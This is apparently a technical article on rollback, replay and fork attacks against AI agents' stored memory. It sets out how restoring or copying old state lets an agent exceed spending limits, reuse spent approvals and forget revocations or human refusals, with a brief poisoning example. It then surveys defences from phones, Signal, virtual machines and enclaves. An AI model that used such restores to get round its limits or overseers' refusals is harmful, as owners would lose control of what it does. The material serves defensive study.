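# Rollback and replay attacks on the persistent memory of AI agents

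## What an agent stores, and what it means to rewind, replay or fork it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it search files, run programs, send messages or move money. The model itself retains nothing between calls, so a program must store whatever the agent appears to remember and later add it to the model's input. This stored material is the agent's persistent memory. It includes the transcript and the agent's notes, and often the records used to decide what the agent may do next, such as how many payments it has made today and which approvals it holds.

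A rollback sets stored memory back to an earlier, genuine version. A replay redelivers or re-executes a genuine past message, result or action. A fork lets two or more copies continue from the same saved state, each with no information about the others. None of these requires forging a record. The agent can follow its rules exactly, using authentic data, and still exceed a limit or act on a permission its owner has withdrawn.

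The rollback problem is older than AI agents. In 2011, Parno, Lorch and colleagues warned in *Memoir*, a paper on protected software modules, that a program may err if someone returns its state to a "correct but stale version".

### What the agent keeps, and who holds it

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a typical case. According to Anthropic's documentation, it stores data including transcripts, prompt history, file snapshots and login credentials in a folder on the user's disk. The transcripts and history are plain text, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them.

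Each new session begins with an empty context. According to Anthropic, two things carry over: instruction files that people write, and notes that the agent writes for itself. The program loads both at the start of every conversation, but the model treats them as context, not as enforced configuration, so a line such as "never deploy without a second reviewer" works only if the model reads it. To block an action whatever the model decides, a user has to set up a separate check that runs before the tool does. If someone restores last month's version of the instruction file, from before anyone added the line about reviewers, the agent no longer has that rule.

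An agent stores much besides memory in the everyday sense. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, also counts lists of open tasks, permissions, access tokens and the conditions under which an agent should act unprompted as part of what an agent stores. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the stored files of agents that run on a user's machine into instructions, memory and configuration, and the configuration can include a schedule of recurring actions. When several agents work together, a saved session may also hold their shared state and a history of which agent ran when, according to *Session Management*, the documentation of the agent framework Strands Agents.

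Long jobs crash or take wrong turns, so developers save checkpoints, which are copies of some of the agent's state that it can restart from. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves one at each step, and its optional Agent Server handles the storage automatically, according to LangChain, the company behind it. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems and found that they differ mainly in how much they save. Some save only the framework's own records, others save project files, and a few save a whole machine with its running processes. Anthropic also hosts memory stores that several agents can share, with an audit log and a function for returning to an earlier version, according to its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

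| System | What a saved version holds | Where it sits | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Conversation, and files changed with its editing tools | The user's disk | The user, from a menu |
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | A database such as SQLite or PostgreSQL | The application built on it |
| Cline, a coding agent | Project files, matched to a point in the task history | A separate Git repository | The user |
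| E2B, a sandbox service | Files, memory and running processes of a sandbox | The cloud service | The developer, who can start several sandboxes from one snapshot |
| Claude Managed Agents | Memory files with their history | Anthropic's platform | The developer |

The host is the machine, operator or service that stores this memory and can stop or restart the agent. In every row of the table, somebody other than the agent chooses which copy it starts from. The agent cannot detect this choice from its own memory, because the restore removed the evidence of what came after the save.

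A restore also does not reverse external effects, such as a payment or a sent message. Anthropic warns that rewinding Claude Code does not undo file changes made by shell commands, let alone anything on another computer.

Products routinely offer these functions, but researchers have studied them much less. Ding and colleagues found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works they examined.

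### Integrity without freshness

Integrity means that nobody has altered data since an authorised party wrote it, while freshness means that the data is the latest authorised version. A record can pass every authenticity check and still be out of date, just as a genuine bank statement from March doesn't show the balance in June. People easily confuse the two properties because passing those checks makes a record seem trustworthy in general.

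The same goes for a digital signature. It shows who wrote a record and that the text is unchanged, but it cannot show that no later record exists, because it was made before any later record. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that storing the signature with the memory doesn't help, because a rollback restores the old signature along with the old memory. In the paper's test of a system that signs every memory entry, the rollback succeeded in all ten trials.

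A program has state continuity if its state only moves forward along one authorised history. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to break it, by returning the state to a stale version or by splitting it into several versions. A replay attack may instead leave the memory alone and repeat an outside input. For instance, the benchmark in *TRAP* (2026) takes real tool results from one task and delivers them in another.

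Developers use some of these words more loosely. LangChain explains that in LangGraph, "replay" means returning to an earlier checkpoint and running the later steps again, including any requests to outside services. One command therefore performs both a rollback and a replay. "Fork" means branching from a past checkpoint with a modified state while keeping the original history. These are debugging tools, and most uses are harmless.

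### Nine refunds under a limit of five

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent that may issue up to five refunds a day. The agent keeps the day's count in its own memory. Before each refund, it reads the count and checks that it is below five. It then pays the refund and adds one to the count.

In the morning, the agent pays one refund, and the host saves a copy of the agent's memory. The agent then pays four more refunds, reaches its limit of five, and correctly refuses the next request. When the host restores the morning copy, the agent reads a count of one and pays another four refunds.

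| Event | Count in the agent's memory | Refunds paid in fact |
|---|---|---|
| First refund, then the host saves a copy | 1 | 1 |
| Four more refunds | 5 | 5 |
| The host restores the copy | 1 | 5 |
| Four more refunds | 5 | 9 |

The agent never issued a refund while its count stood at five. Its final record shows five refunds, which is within the limit, and only the bank's ledger shows all nine. Signing the count would not have prevented this, because the agent did write the restored value of "one" that morning, so its signature would still have been valid.

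A fork produces the same total without restoring a running agent. Suppose two copies start from the morning save, each with its own queue of customers. Each copy begins at one, pays four refunds and stops at five. Those eight refunds and the one from before the save again make nine. The count never falls in either copy, so both would pass a check that compares each copy's count with its own past counts.

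If the limit is *L* and *n* runs continue from a save made at count *s*, the shop can pay up to *s* + *n*(*L* − *s*) refunds, whether the runs happen one after another or side by side. Here that is 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, and a third run would bring it to 13. A save made at a count of zero would allow five refunds per run, and one made at five would allow no more. Unless something outside the agent stops it, the total can exceed five and depends on how often somebody restarts from the save.

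Suppose instead that the memory is left alone, but one customer's genuine refund request is delivered twice. The agent pays that customer twice and counts both payments. The daily limit holds this time, but the shop can no longer rely on each request leading to only one payment. Payment services often guard against this with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request.

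If the payment service had kept its own count of refunds, it would have stopped the sixth one in both the rollback and the fork, because restoring or copying the agent leaves that count unchanged.

### Limits, approvals, revocations and refusals

The count of one in the saved copy was correct when the agent wrote it. In the afternoon, the agent needed to know whether it had paid only one refund *so far*, and an old record cannot establish a total up to the present. Every rate limit depends on such a total.

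Restoring an older copy of an agent's memory can make a used one-time approval look unused. The approval and its use are stored in separate records, and a copy made between the two contains only the approval. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug report about Vault, a program that stores passwords and access tokens, in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored a snapshot.

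Revocations also depend on later records. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a project file first approves an outside vendor for code reviews, and a later version bars that vendor from confidential work. An agent that starts from the older file finds a clear and properly authorised instruction to use the vendor.

Refusals may be the easiest memories for an agent to lose, because a refusal often exists only as a line in a transcript. If a user tells an agent not to delete a folder, and someone then restores the agent to the moment before it asked, the agent has no record of the refusal. According to LangChain's documentation, pauses for human approval always trigger again when an application returns to a checkpoint before them. This is sensible for debugging, but it also means that a refused request can be made again, perhaps to a different or more tired person.

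A rollback removes the most recent events from an agent's memory, so its effect depends on what those events were. If the last event granted a permission, the agent loses it and somebody has to grant it again, which is a nuisance. If the last event used up, withdrew or refused a permission, the agent regains a power that the event had taken away. Many other memories, such as the command that builds a project, can revert to a week-old version without harm. Freshness matters most for records that give or withhold authority, and Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works they examined dealt with authority.

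### How rollback differs from memory poisoning

Memory poisoning plants false or malicious content in an agent's memory. *PerMIT* (2026) lists several ways to do this: an attacker can write to the memory store directly, submit ordinary queries, or leave the content in a web page or file that the agent will read. The planted text may have no effect until a later session. In a hypothetical case that Microsoft published in June 2026, a user opens a shared document with hidden instructions and nothing happens. Days later, in an unrelated conversation, the instructions take effect and the attacker starts receiving the user's schedule.

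To defend against poisoning, Microsoft inspects content before its assistant stores it and removes what looks like an attack, while other systems check where a record came from. Neither check detects a rollback, because the old record contains no malicious text and its author was authorised to write it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) contrasts this problem with six families of injection attack. In all six, an attacker wrote the harmful record, so checking its origin can in principle catch it. A revoked policy that the organisation wrote itself passes every such check. An agent would catch it by checking, when it reads the record, whether the record is still in force.

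In practice, the two problems also call for conflicting defences. The obvious fix for a poisoned memory is to restore a clean earlier copy. Chen and colleagues found that protected backups repaired every corruption they tested, though someone still had to choose a trustworthy recovery point. A host therefore has to allow some restores, but it needs a way to distinguish authorised restores from unauthorised ones and to carry forward the counts and revocations that the earlier state lacks.

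### Hostile hosts, exploited restores and plain faults

A hostile host, either the machine's operator or an intruder with access to its disks, swaps in the older copy on purpose. Jin and colleagues assume an adversary who can crash the agent at any moment and can read and change any unprotected file. Encryption and authentication prevent this adversary from altering a file undetected. The few attacks that remain include deleting the file and rolling it back to an older version.

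An attacker can also exploit an ordinary restore function on a host that works as designed, without tampering with a stored file. Zheng and colleagues describe an outside service that makes an agent crash just after a payment. The framework then restores the agent automatically, and the agent pays again. They also describe an employee who uses the rewind feature to return an agent to a point when it still held an unused approval.

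Rollback and replay often happen without an adversary. *Ariadne*, by Strackx and Piessens, starts from the fact that computers crash, reboot and lose power unexpectedly, and that programs must then recover from whatever they last stored. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found user reports of repeated tool calls or similar trouble for every one, including emails sent twice and repeated charges. These reports show that the fault is widespread, but not how often it occurs. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) measures more systematically how five frameworks behave on three kinds of storage when they resume. Wu and colleagues stress that the failures they study don't require a corrupted checkpoint, because each part of the saved state can be restored correctly and still be inconsistent with the other parts or with the outside world.

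A revoked policy can return even without a restore. Shen and colleagues gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question. Two of the systems returned both records and ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than two out of five trials. This is partly because the model usually receives only the text of each record, while the dates and "revoked" marks stay in the database, so nothing in its input shows which of the two contradictory policies applies.

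The cause determines which remedy is enough. A log of completed payments can handle crashes and exploited rewinds, provided that a restore leaves the log unchanged. If a hostile host also stores the log, it can roll back the log together with the agent's state. Jin and colleagues conclude that the reference for the latest state must be kept outside the host.

### The basic cryptographic tools

A hash is a short value that a fixed procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and if the procedure is sound, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the shop records the hash of its agent's latest memory somewhere the host cannot reach, it can later check that the host has returned exactly that memory.

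A hash chain applies this to a log. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every link after it. But cutting entries off the end still leaves a valid chain. If the log is cut back to one refund, only someone who knows the newest hash can tell that four entries are missing.

A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. The root covers the whole collection, yet proving that one record belongs to a collection of a million takes only about twenty hashes. An older root remains valid for the older collection.

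An owner creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature ties an exact text to the owner, but it doesn't show what the owner signed afterwards.

All of these tools can establish integrity, but establishing freshness requires something that the host cannot roll back or predict. One example is a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The requester sends a nonce and accepts only a signed reply that contains it, so replaying an old reply fails. This proves that the reply is recent, but the memory behind it may still be old.

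A monotonic counter can go up but never down. A program raises the counter at every save and writes the new value into the saved copy. When it loads a copy, it compares that value with the counter. If the agent in the refund example saved after each payment, the morning copy would contain a lower value than the counter, and the agent could refuse to start. Protected enclaves can use such counters to recognise outdated saved state.

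An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated area of a computer where a program can run without the host being able to read or alter it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) classes TEEs among "trusted computers", systems meant to guarantee that a program does what its code specifies. This protection covers the program while it runs, but any data it needs after a restart is usually encrypted and stored on a disk that the host controls.

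Remote attestation lets a distant party check what is running in such an area, typically through a statement that the hardware signs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the internet standards body IETF, says the purpose is to let one end of a connection know whether the other is in an intended operating state. The document lists synchronised clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers (markers that all parties receive at intervals) as ways to establish that a statement is recent. Nonces are the common choice, according to *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026). A fresh attestation can confirm that the shop's agent is running the right code, but it doesn't show whether that code has loaded the current refund count or the one from this morning unless the attested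 statement also covers the agent's memory and someone knows what the latest memory should be.

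## Passcode limits and virtual machines: two cases from before AI agents

### The iPhone 5c's count of wrong passcodes

A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values, so it protects a phone only if the phone restricts guessing. The iPhone 5c's decryption key depended on both the passcode and a secret number inside that phone's processor, so an attacker had to make every guess on the phone itself rather than on a faster computer with a copy of the encrypted data. After five wrong guesses in a row, the phone imposed a wait of about five seconds, and further wrong guesses raised the wait to one minute and eventually to an hour. Owners could also set the phone to erase all its data after ten wrong guesses.

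The iPhone 5c kept its count of wrong passcode guesses in its main storage, a NAND flash memory chip separate from the processor. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) showed that copying this storage ("mirroring") and later restoring the copy also restored the earlier count, without breaking the encryption. The phone then accepted six more guesses before imposing a one-minute wait, at which point Skorobogatov could restore the copy again. The count therefore never reached ten, when the phone would erase itself.

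Each round of six guesses took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 codes would take about 40 hours. With several copies prepared in advance, a round took 45 seconds and the total fell to about 20 hours. A six-digit passcode has a hundred times as many values and would take up to three months. Skorobogatov calculated these totals from the length of a single round and did not run a complete search, but he did demonstrate that the count went back and the phone accepted new guesses. His equipment cost less than $100.

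The result was also awkward for the FBI, whose director, James Comey, had told reporters in March 2016 that mirroring "doesn't work". Earlier that year the FBI had gone to court to make Apple write software that would disable some of the protections on a terrorism suspect's iPhone 5c. It dropped the case in March, after getting into the phone without Apple's help.

Later iPhones keep the count of passcode attempts where restoring the main storage can't change it. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a separate security processor, present in every iPhone since the 5s, that has its own small store on a dedicated connection. In devices first released from autumn 2020 onwards, this store contains "counter lockboxes". Each lockbox holds a count, a maximum number of attempts and a value for checking the passcode, and it protects a secret the phone needs to decrypt the user's data.

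When somebody enters a passcode, the store first raises the count. If the new count exceeds the maximum, the store erases the lockbox. Otherwise it checks the passcode and, if it is correct, releases the secret and resets the count to zero. If the store checked the passcode before raising the count, an attacker could cut the power after each wrong guess, before the count went up. According to Apple, restarting the phone during a wait makes the wait begin again. An old copy of the main storage contains the encrypted files, but not the old count or an erased secret. Apple uses the same store to revoke old data when a user changes the passcode or removes a fingerprint or payment card.

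This goes further than the advice in the 2016 study. Skorobogatov thought that Apple's protections for the storage chip relied mostly on obscurity. He recommended stronger authentication between processor and storage, with a challenge-and-response exchange to prevent replay. He also advised users to choose passcodes of at least six digits or, better, eight characters. More broadly, he concluded that designers who know mirroring is possible can build systems that resist it.

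### Signal's limit on PIN guesses

The messaging app Signal has a similar problem, except that the attacker could be whoever runs the servers, including Signal itself. Users who lose their phones need to recover certain secrets from those servers, but Signal's staff must not be able to read those secrets. Signal's Secure Value Recovery (SVR) service releases a user's secret only to someone who enters the right PIN. In 2020 Signal also began using SVR to back up contact lists, and *A few thoughts about Signal's secure value recovery* (2020) criticised the company for switching this on without a clear explanation.

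A server can slow guessing by making each attempt require a lot of computation. But as Signal's *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* points out, some PINs are so weak that no practical amount of slowing would protect them. The service therefore needs a fixed limit on guesses that the operator can't lift. Signal enforces this limit inside an enclave.

Suppose the enclave saved its guess counts to disk in encrypted form. The operator could make a few guesses at a user's PIN, restart the enclave from the file saved before those guesses, and then make the same number of guesses again. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* that such a rollback could give an attacker unlimited guesses. Finding a four-digit PIN would take at most 10,000, and the operator has the records of millions of users, whereas the iPhone attacker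 had one phone.

Signal's solution is to never write the counts to disk. The whole database stays in the enclave's memory, so there is no saved file to swap. A crash destroys everything in that memory, so Signal replicates the database across several enclaves on different machines. These machines have to agree on each new count before any of them answers the user. Otherwise, an operator could fork the database by cutting the machines off from one another, then use up the full allowance of guesses on each one.

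The machines reach agreement using a version of Raft, a standard protocol in which one machine acts as leader and sends every change to the rest. A change takes effect once a majority has stored it. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so the majority that elects a new leader later will include a machine that has stored the change.

Standard Raft assumes that machines may crash but don't go back in time. Someone with physical access to a server, such as an employee of the cloud company, might be able to set parts of an enclave's memory back while it runs. Connell and colleagues found that with standard Raft, rolling back the leader alone would be enough for unlimited guesses, because the leader could write a new entry over the old one and the others would accept it. They made several changes to prevent this:

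- The log is a hash chain, so the other machines reject a leader whose history differs from theirs.
- More than a simple majority must store each change. With *m* machines, of which up to *s* may suffer a rollback, the number required is ⌊(*m* + *s*)/2⌋ + 1.
- The machines exchange a second round of messages, in which they promise not to delete an entry, before it takes effect.
- A Merkle tree covers the database and the latest log entry, so an attacker can't mix old pages of memory with new ones unnoticed.

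Signal's production system had seven machines and was designed to withstand the rollback of two, so five machines had to store each change. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members. If an attacker rolls back two of those three, the third still has the latest count. Connell and colleagues proved that the protocol is safe as long as an attacker can roll back no more than two machines at once. The protection makes the system somewhat less reliable, because seven machines can survive three crashes under standard Raft but only two under Signal's version.

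The 2024 paper describes a third generation of the service, SVR3, which also divides each secret among three kinds of enclave at three cloud companies. Signal seems to have since abandoned SVR3. Beeper's *Releases*, the release notes for a modified copy of Signal's software library, list the complete removal of SVR3 support in March 2025, and Signal's *Releases* from July 2025 add new enclaves for the second generation, SVR2. According to Connell and colleagues, SVR2 uses the same agreement protocol, so it has the same defence against rollback. But SVR2 relies on a single kind of enclave, so an attacker who completely broke that hardware could bypass the guess limit without a rollback.

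Keeping everything in memory makes maintenance harder, because rebooting a machine erases its data. When the hardware needs a security update, Signal has to add updated machines one at a time and retire the old ones. If too many machines fail at once, the secrets are lost. Signal accepts this risk, writing, "We'll happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". Most users would lose nothing, because their phones keep a copy of the secret and can upload it again. Only people who had lost their phones and not yet recovered the secret would be locked out.

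A long enough key avoids the need for a counter. Signal's message backups use a 64-character key generated on the user's device (jimio, 2025, *Introducing Signal Secure Backups*). Nobody could guess such a key, even with unlimited attempts, but few people could remember it, and a user who loses it can never recover the backup.

A system that protects short PINs by limiting guesses has to store a count of them. Connell and colleagues concluded that storing the count on disk would be cheaper than keeping it in memory but would make rollback much easier, because an attacker could do it with software alone.

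### Virtual machines that repeat their random numbers

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The software that manages it can save a snapshot of its complete state, including its working memory, and later restart it from that moment. Researchers had already suggested that reusing a snapshot might be dangerous, but *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) was the first paper to report cases in real software. It found several, which involved random numbers rather than a recorded limit or permission.

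A computer typically computes random numbers from a stored internal state, into which it mixes unpredictable events such as the timing of mouse movements. A snapshot copies that state and may also copy random numbers that a program has generated but not yet used. If the machine starts twice from the same snapshot, it can therefore use the same random numbers twice. An outsider still couldn't have predicted them, but much of cryptography also requires that they never repeat.

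Digital signatures show how badly this can go wrong. In DSA, one of the signature methods available to web servers at the time, the server picks a new random number *k* for each signature. If *x* is the server's private key and *h* is the hash of the message, the signature consists of a value *r*, which depends on *k* but not on the message, and a value

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *xr*),

with the arithmetic done modulo a public prime number. Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows *h*, *r* and *s*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *x*. If the server uses the same *k* for a different message, there are two equations for the same two unknowns, and simple algebra gives the private key. Whoever has that key can impersonate the server.

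Browsers had a different weakness. In the most common way of setting up a secure connection at the time, the browser chose a random secret and sent it encrypted to the website, and both sides derived the session keys from it. If a browser sent the same secret to two websites, the owner of the first could decrypt its traffic with the second.

Ristenpart and Yilek tested four browsers. After a restore, Firefox sent the same secret to two different sites in every trial, on both Windows and Linux, unless the user first moved the mouse enough to generate about a hundred events. Chrome on Linux did the same if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot. On Windows, Chrome, Internet Explorer and Safari never repeated a secret across sites. They ran only three trials for each combination, but the results were consistent.

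They also tested Apache, then the most widely used software for secure websites. For each setup, they started a server five times from one snapshot and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows how many pairs included signatures made with the same random number.

| Virtual machine software | Clock corrected after restore | Repeats, real computer left running | Repeats, real computer restarted before each run |
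|---|---|---|---|
| VMware | No | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| VMware | Yes | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| VirtualBox | Yes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Apache added new material to its random state before handling each request, but by default this was only the time, a process number and some of the program's memory, all of which could be identical after every restore. Correcting the clock should have fixed this, but restored machines often began answering requests before they had corrected it. VirtualBox took almost exactly the same time to resume on every run, which would explain why it did worst.

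People had good reasons to restore these machines. Security experts recommended running a browser in a virtual machine so that the user could return to a clean snapshot after an infection, and administrators used snapshots to recover crashed servers quickly. Having each program ask the operating system for new random numbers just before using them may not help, because the snapshot also includes the operating system's generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) later documented cases in which Linux's generator produced the same bits each time the machine resumed.

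### How cloud platforms flag a restored machine

Cloud companies have a strong incentive to start many virtual machines from one snapshot, because some programs take a long time to initialise and a snapshot taken afterwards lets every new machine skip that work. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) reports restores in as little as four milliseconds with Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines.

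The main remedy is an identifier that the host places in the virtual machine's memory. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies it as a random 128-bit value that changes whenever someone restores the machine from a snapshot or backup, or clones it. It stays the same when the machine pauses, reboots or moves to another host while running. Software that finds a new value should reseed its random number generator, replace identifiers that are supposed to be unique and discard cached state. QEMU's *Virtual Machine Generation ID Device* adds the example of a machine that can mark its copy of a shared database as possibly out of date.

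Linux has supported the identifier since version 5.18 on most systems, and Firecracker writes a new one and notifies the machine each time it resumes from a snapshot. Linux then immediately reseeds its own generator, but some applications keep separate random state, and Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* states that its fix covers only the operating system's own interfaces. Chalios (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, noted that all other generators and supposedly unique identifiers were still identical after a clone. NetBSD's *acpivmgenid(4)* describes a counter that goes up after a clone so that applications know to reseed too, but it helps only those that check it.

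The mechanism also has a timing weakness. The slides for FOSDEM's *#snapsafety* (2024), a conference talk from Amazon Web Services, call it "slightly racy" because a program may use an old value before the machine has handled the notification of a change. The identifier also works only if the host is honest, since the host writes it and a hostile one could restore an old snapshot and leave the identifier unchanged. A cloud company can therefore use it to protect customers from accidental repeats, but it does not protect against a hostile operator, as Signal's design is meant to.

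Ristenpart and Yilek had called for programs to draw their random numbers at the moment of use, from a source outside the snapshot such as a hardware generator. But they expected random number generators to keep failing in new ways, so they mainly concluded that cryptography should stay as secure as possible when its random numbers are bad. Their method, called hedging, replaces the random number with a hash of that number, the message and any secret key involved. If a restored server repeats a random number but signs a different message, the hash is still different. They proved that hedged signatures remain unforgeable even when an attacker chooses the random numbers. Hedged encryption is weaker, since it still reveals whether two messages were identical when the random number repeats.

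Hedging made DSA signing with a 1024-bit key about 8% slower and had no noticeable effect on the time needed to open a secure connection. But it protects only cryptographic operations, and the two researchers suspected that resetting virtual machines would cause other practical security problems too.

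## Protected enclaves whose saved state can be swapped for an older copy

Signal can keep its guess counts in memory because it runs several machines and accepts losing the data if too many of them fail. Most enclave programs have to survive a restart, so they write their state to a disk that the host controls.

An enclave usually protects its saved state by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key that depends on the processor and on the identity of the program or its developer. The host can store the sealed file but can't read it, and the enclave will detect any change to it. But the host also decides when the enclave stops and which file it gets when it starts again. An old sealed file decrypts as well as a new one, because the key is the same.

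*Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes a real customer with this problem. A company supplied machine-learning software to a client, which ran it on its own computers with its own training data. The company wanted to limit how many models the client could produce. An enclave would keep the client from reading or changing the software, but the client could still restore an older copy of the file system and train more models than the contract allowed.

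*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) describes a cloud operator who looks at sensitive data and then rolls back the audit log. It also notes that cloud platforms restart programs often, which gives a host many chances to swap a file. A host can also start several enclaves from one sealed file. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who gets around a limit on password guesses by spreading them over several such clones.

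SCONE, a system for running ordinary programs in enclaves, can store a hash of the latest files either on a remote server or, for speed, in a local "vault file". Hartono and colleagues point out that an attacker who restores an older copy of the whole local disk also restores the older vault file.

### A version number, a counter and a crash

The standard remedy is a monotonic counter, whose value the enclave writes into each saved copy. When the enclave restarts, it continues only if the value in the copy equals the counter's current value.

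Writing the copy and raising the counter are separate operations, so a crash can happen between them. Suppose the refund agent runs in an enclave with *v* = *c* = 7 and three refunds on record. It pays a fourth refund, and the machine loses power halfway through the save.

| | Counter first | Save first |
|---|---|---|
| Done before the crash | *c* rises to 8 | A copy with *v* = 8 reaches the disk |
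| Left after the crash | Newest copy is 7, counter is 8 | Copies 7 and 8, counter is 7 |
| At restart | No copy matches | Copy 7 matches, so the agent can pay a "fourth" refund again |

If the enclave increments the counter before saving its state and is interrupted between the two steps, even an honest host is locked out. The host would need a copy numbered 8, which the enclave never wrote. Parno and colleagues point out that the counter will always be at least one ahead of any copy the host can supply, so the program will never run again.

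If the save comes first, a dishonest host can present copy 7, which shows three refunds. The agent then pays another, so the shop has paid five refunds while the record shows four. An honest host would present copy 8, but the rule *v* = *c* rejects it. To survive this crash, a program therefore has to accept a copy one step ahead of the counter as well, which lets the host choose between copy 7 and copy 8.

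The agent could prevent this double payment by waiting to pay until the counter has gone up, but the host can still crash the enclave before then, restart it from copy 7 and give it a different request. The disk then holds two different copies numbered 8, and both will match once the counter reaches 8. Niu and colleagues attribute the trouble with both orders to the fact that a counter value doesn't identify one particular state. They place Ariadne, a design by Strackx and Piessens, in the save-first group. It recovers from power loss and needs to flip only one bit of permanent memory per update, but Niu and colleagues judge it vulnerable to forks.

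### Treating every crash as an attack

PALÆMON, built by Gregor and colleagues, stores keys and file hashes for other enclaves, so a rollback of its database could undo the protection of every program that relies on it. It updates the counter before saving its state and tries to make lock-outs rare.

When PALÆMON starts, the version in its database must equal the hardware counter. Suppose both are 7. Before accepting any request, PALÆMON raises the counter to 8 and checks that it is now exactly one more than the version. A higvalue would mean that somebody has started a second instance from the same database. While PALÆMON runs, the database stays at version 7 and the counter is at 8, so a copy made during the run can't be used for a restart. At a normal shutdown, PALÆMON stops taking new requests, finishes the ones in progress, writes version 8 to the database and exits.

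The counter increases once per run, however many updates the service handles. Intel's counters for SGX, its enclave technology, could increase at most 20 times a second. Gregor and colleagues calculated that waiting for the counter at every update would limit a single application to about 13 updates a second.

If PALÆMON crashes, its database is left at 7 while the counter is at 8, so that instance can't restart. Gregor and colleagues explicitly treat a crash as an attack. They assume well-maintained machines with backup power and a second instance that can take over. That rule is reasonable for a professionally run data centre but would be a poor one for an agent on somebody's laptop.

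The programs that PALÆMON protects have more flexible rules. Each one sends PALÆMON a new hash of its files whenever it closes a file, flushes data to disk or exits. In "strict mode", a program may restart only if it sent its final hash when it last exited. After a crash, a board of stakeholders can approve a restart from a particular state. The board's threshold is normally set so that at least one honest member must agree, so any exception needs approval from someone outside the host's control.

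### Memoir's record of the request history

Parno and colleagues had already found a way to survive crashes without giving the host a choice. Their system from 2011, Memoir, replaces the version number with a hash of every request the program has received, in order. If *r*ₙ is the *n*th request and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

*H*₀ = 0 and *H*ₙ = Hash(*H*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ).

Memoir keeps the latest value in the permanent memory of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. The value takes up 20 bytes however long the history is. Each saved copy carries the value for the history that led to it. When the program has handled seven requests and an eighth arrives, the following happens:

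1. Ordinary software on the host writes request 8 to disk, next to copy 7.
2. The protected program receives both. It checks that copy 7 is authentic and that its hash equals the one in the chip, *H*₇.
3. The program computes *H*₈ from *H*₇ and the request, and writes it to the chip.
4. Only now does the program carry out the request. It returns the answer and copy 8.

Suppose the machine crashes after step 3. The chip holds *H*₈, but the disk holds only copy 7 and request 8. At restart, the program combines the hash in copy 7 with the request the host offers. If the result is *H*₈, this must be the request it was handling before the crash, so it runs it again and produces the missing answer and copy. If the host offers a different request, the hashes don't match and the program refuses. This check lets an honest host always recover if it has kept both files, while limiting a dishonest host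 to repeating what it has already done.

This works only if the second run gives the same result as the first, so Memoir requires the program to be deterministic. The program must receive the time as part of a request, and its random numbers come from a generator whose internal state is part of the saved copy. A rerun therefore reuses the same random numbers, as the restored web servers did, but this is harmless here because the request is also the same. Memoir did not support multithreaded programs, although Parno and colleagues noted that methods existed for making them deterministic.

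Memoir records the request before running it, just as Apple's store raises its count before checking a passcode. Otherwise, an attacker in either system could learn from the running time whether a guess was right and cut the power before the guess was counted. Parno and colleagues rejected a two-stage design, in which the host would receive an encrypted result and then confirm the request, because the size of the result and the time taken might already reveal whether a guess was right.

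Memoir's guarantee covers programs that only take a request and return an answer. If a program also makes a payment, rerunning it sends the payment again, and only the bank can detect the duplicate. A language model agent would also have to store every model reply and tool result as an input, because calling the model or tool again might return something different.

Parno and colleagues wrote machine-checked proofs, totaling 5,816 steps, that Memoir never lets a program's state leave its one legal history. They also built three test programs that a successful rollback would have defeated. One released a secret in exchange for a short password and demanded a longer one after three wrong attempts. Another answered statistical questions about a private database until a privacy budget ran out. The third provided counters for other systems.

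Rollback protection added 76 milliseconds to each request: 43 to write the request to disk and 33 to write to the chip. Wear was a bigger problem than the delay. The chip's permanent memory was expected to last about 100,000 writes, so a program that saved once a second would wear it out in less than 28 hours.

A faster version, Memoir-Opt, keeps the running hash in a chip register that is cleared at every restart, and copies it to permanent memory just before shutdown. This needs only two permanent writes per boot, and Parno and colleagues estimated that the memory would last more than 136 years at that rate. But if the power fails before the final copy, the running hash is lost. A marker in permanent memory reveals the loss, and the program refuses to continue. Memoir-Opt therefore needs a backup power supply, much like PALÆMON. It saved only 17 milliseconds per request, and Parno and colleagues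 had not yet built the hardware trigger that would make the final copy during a crash.

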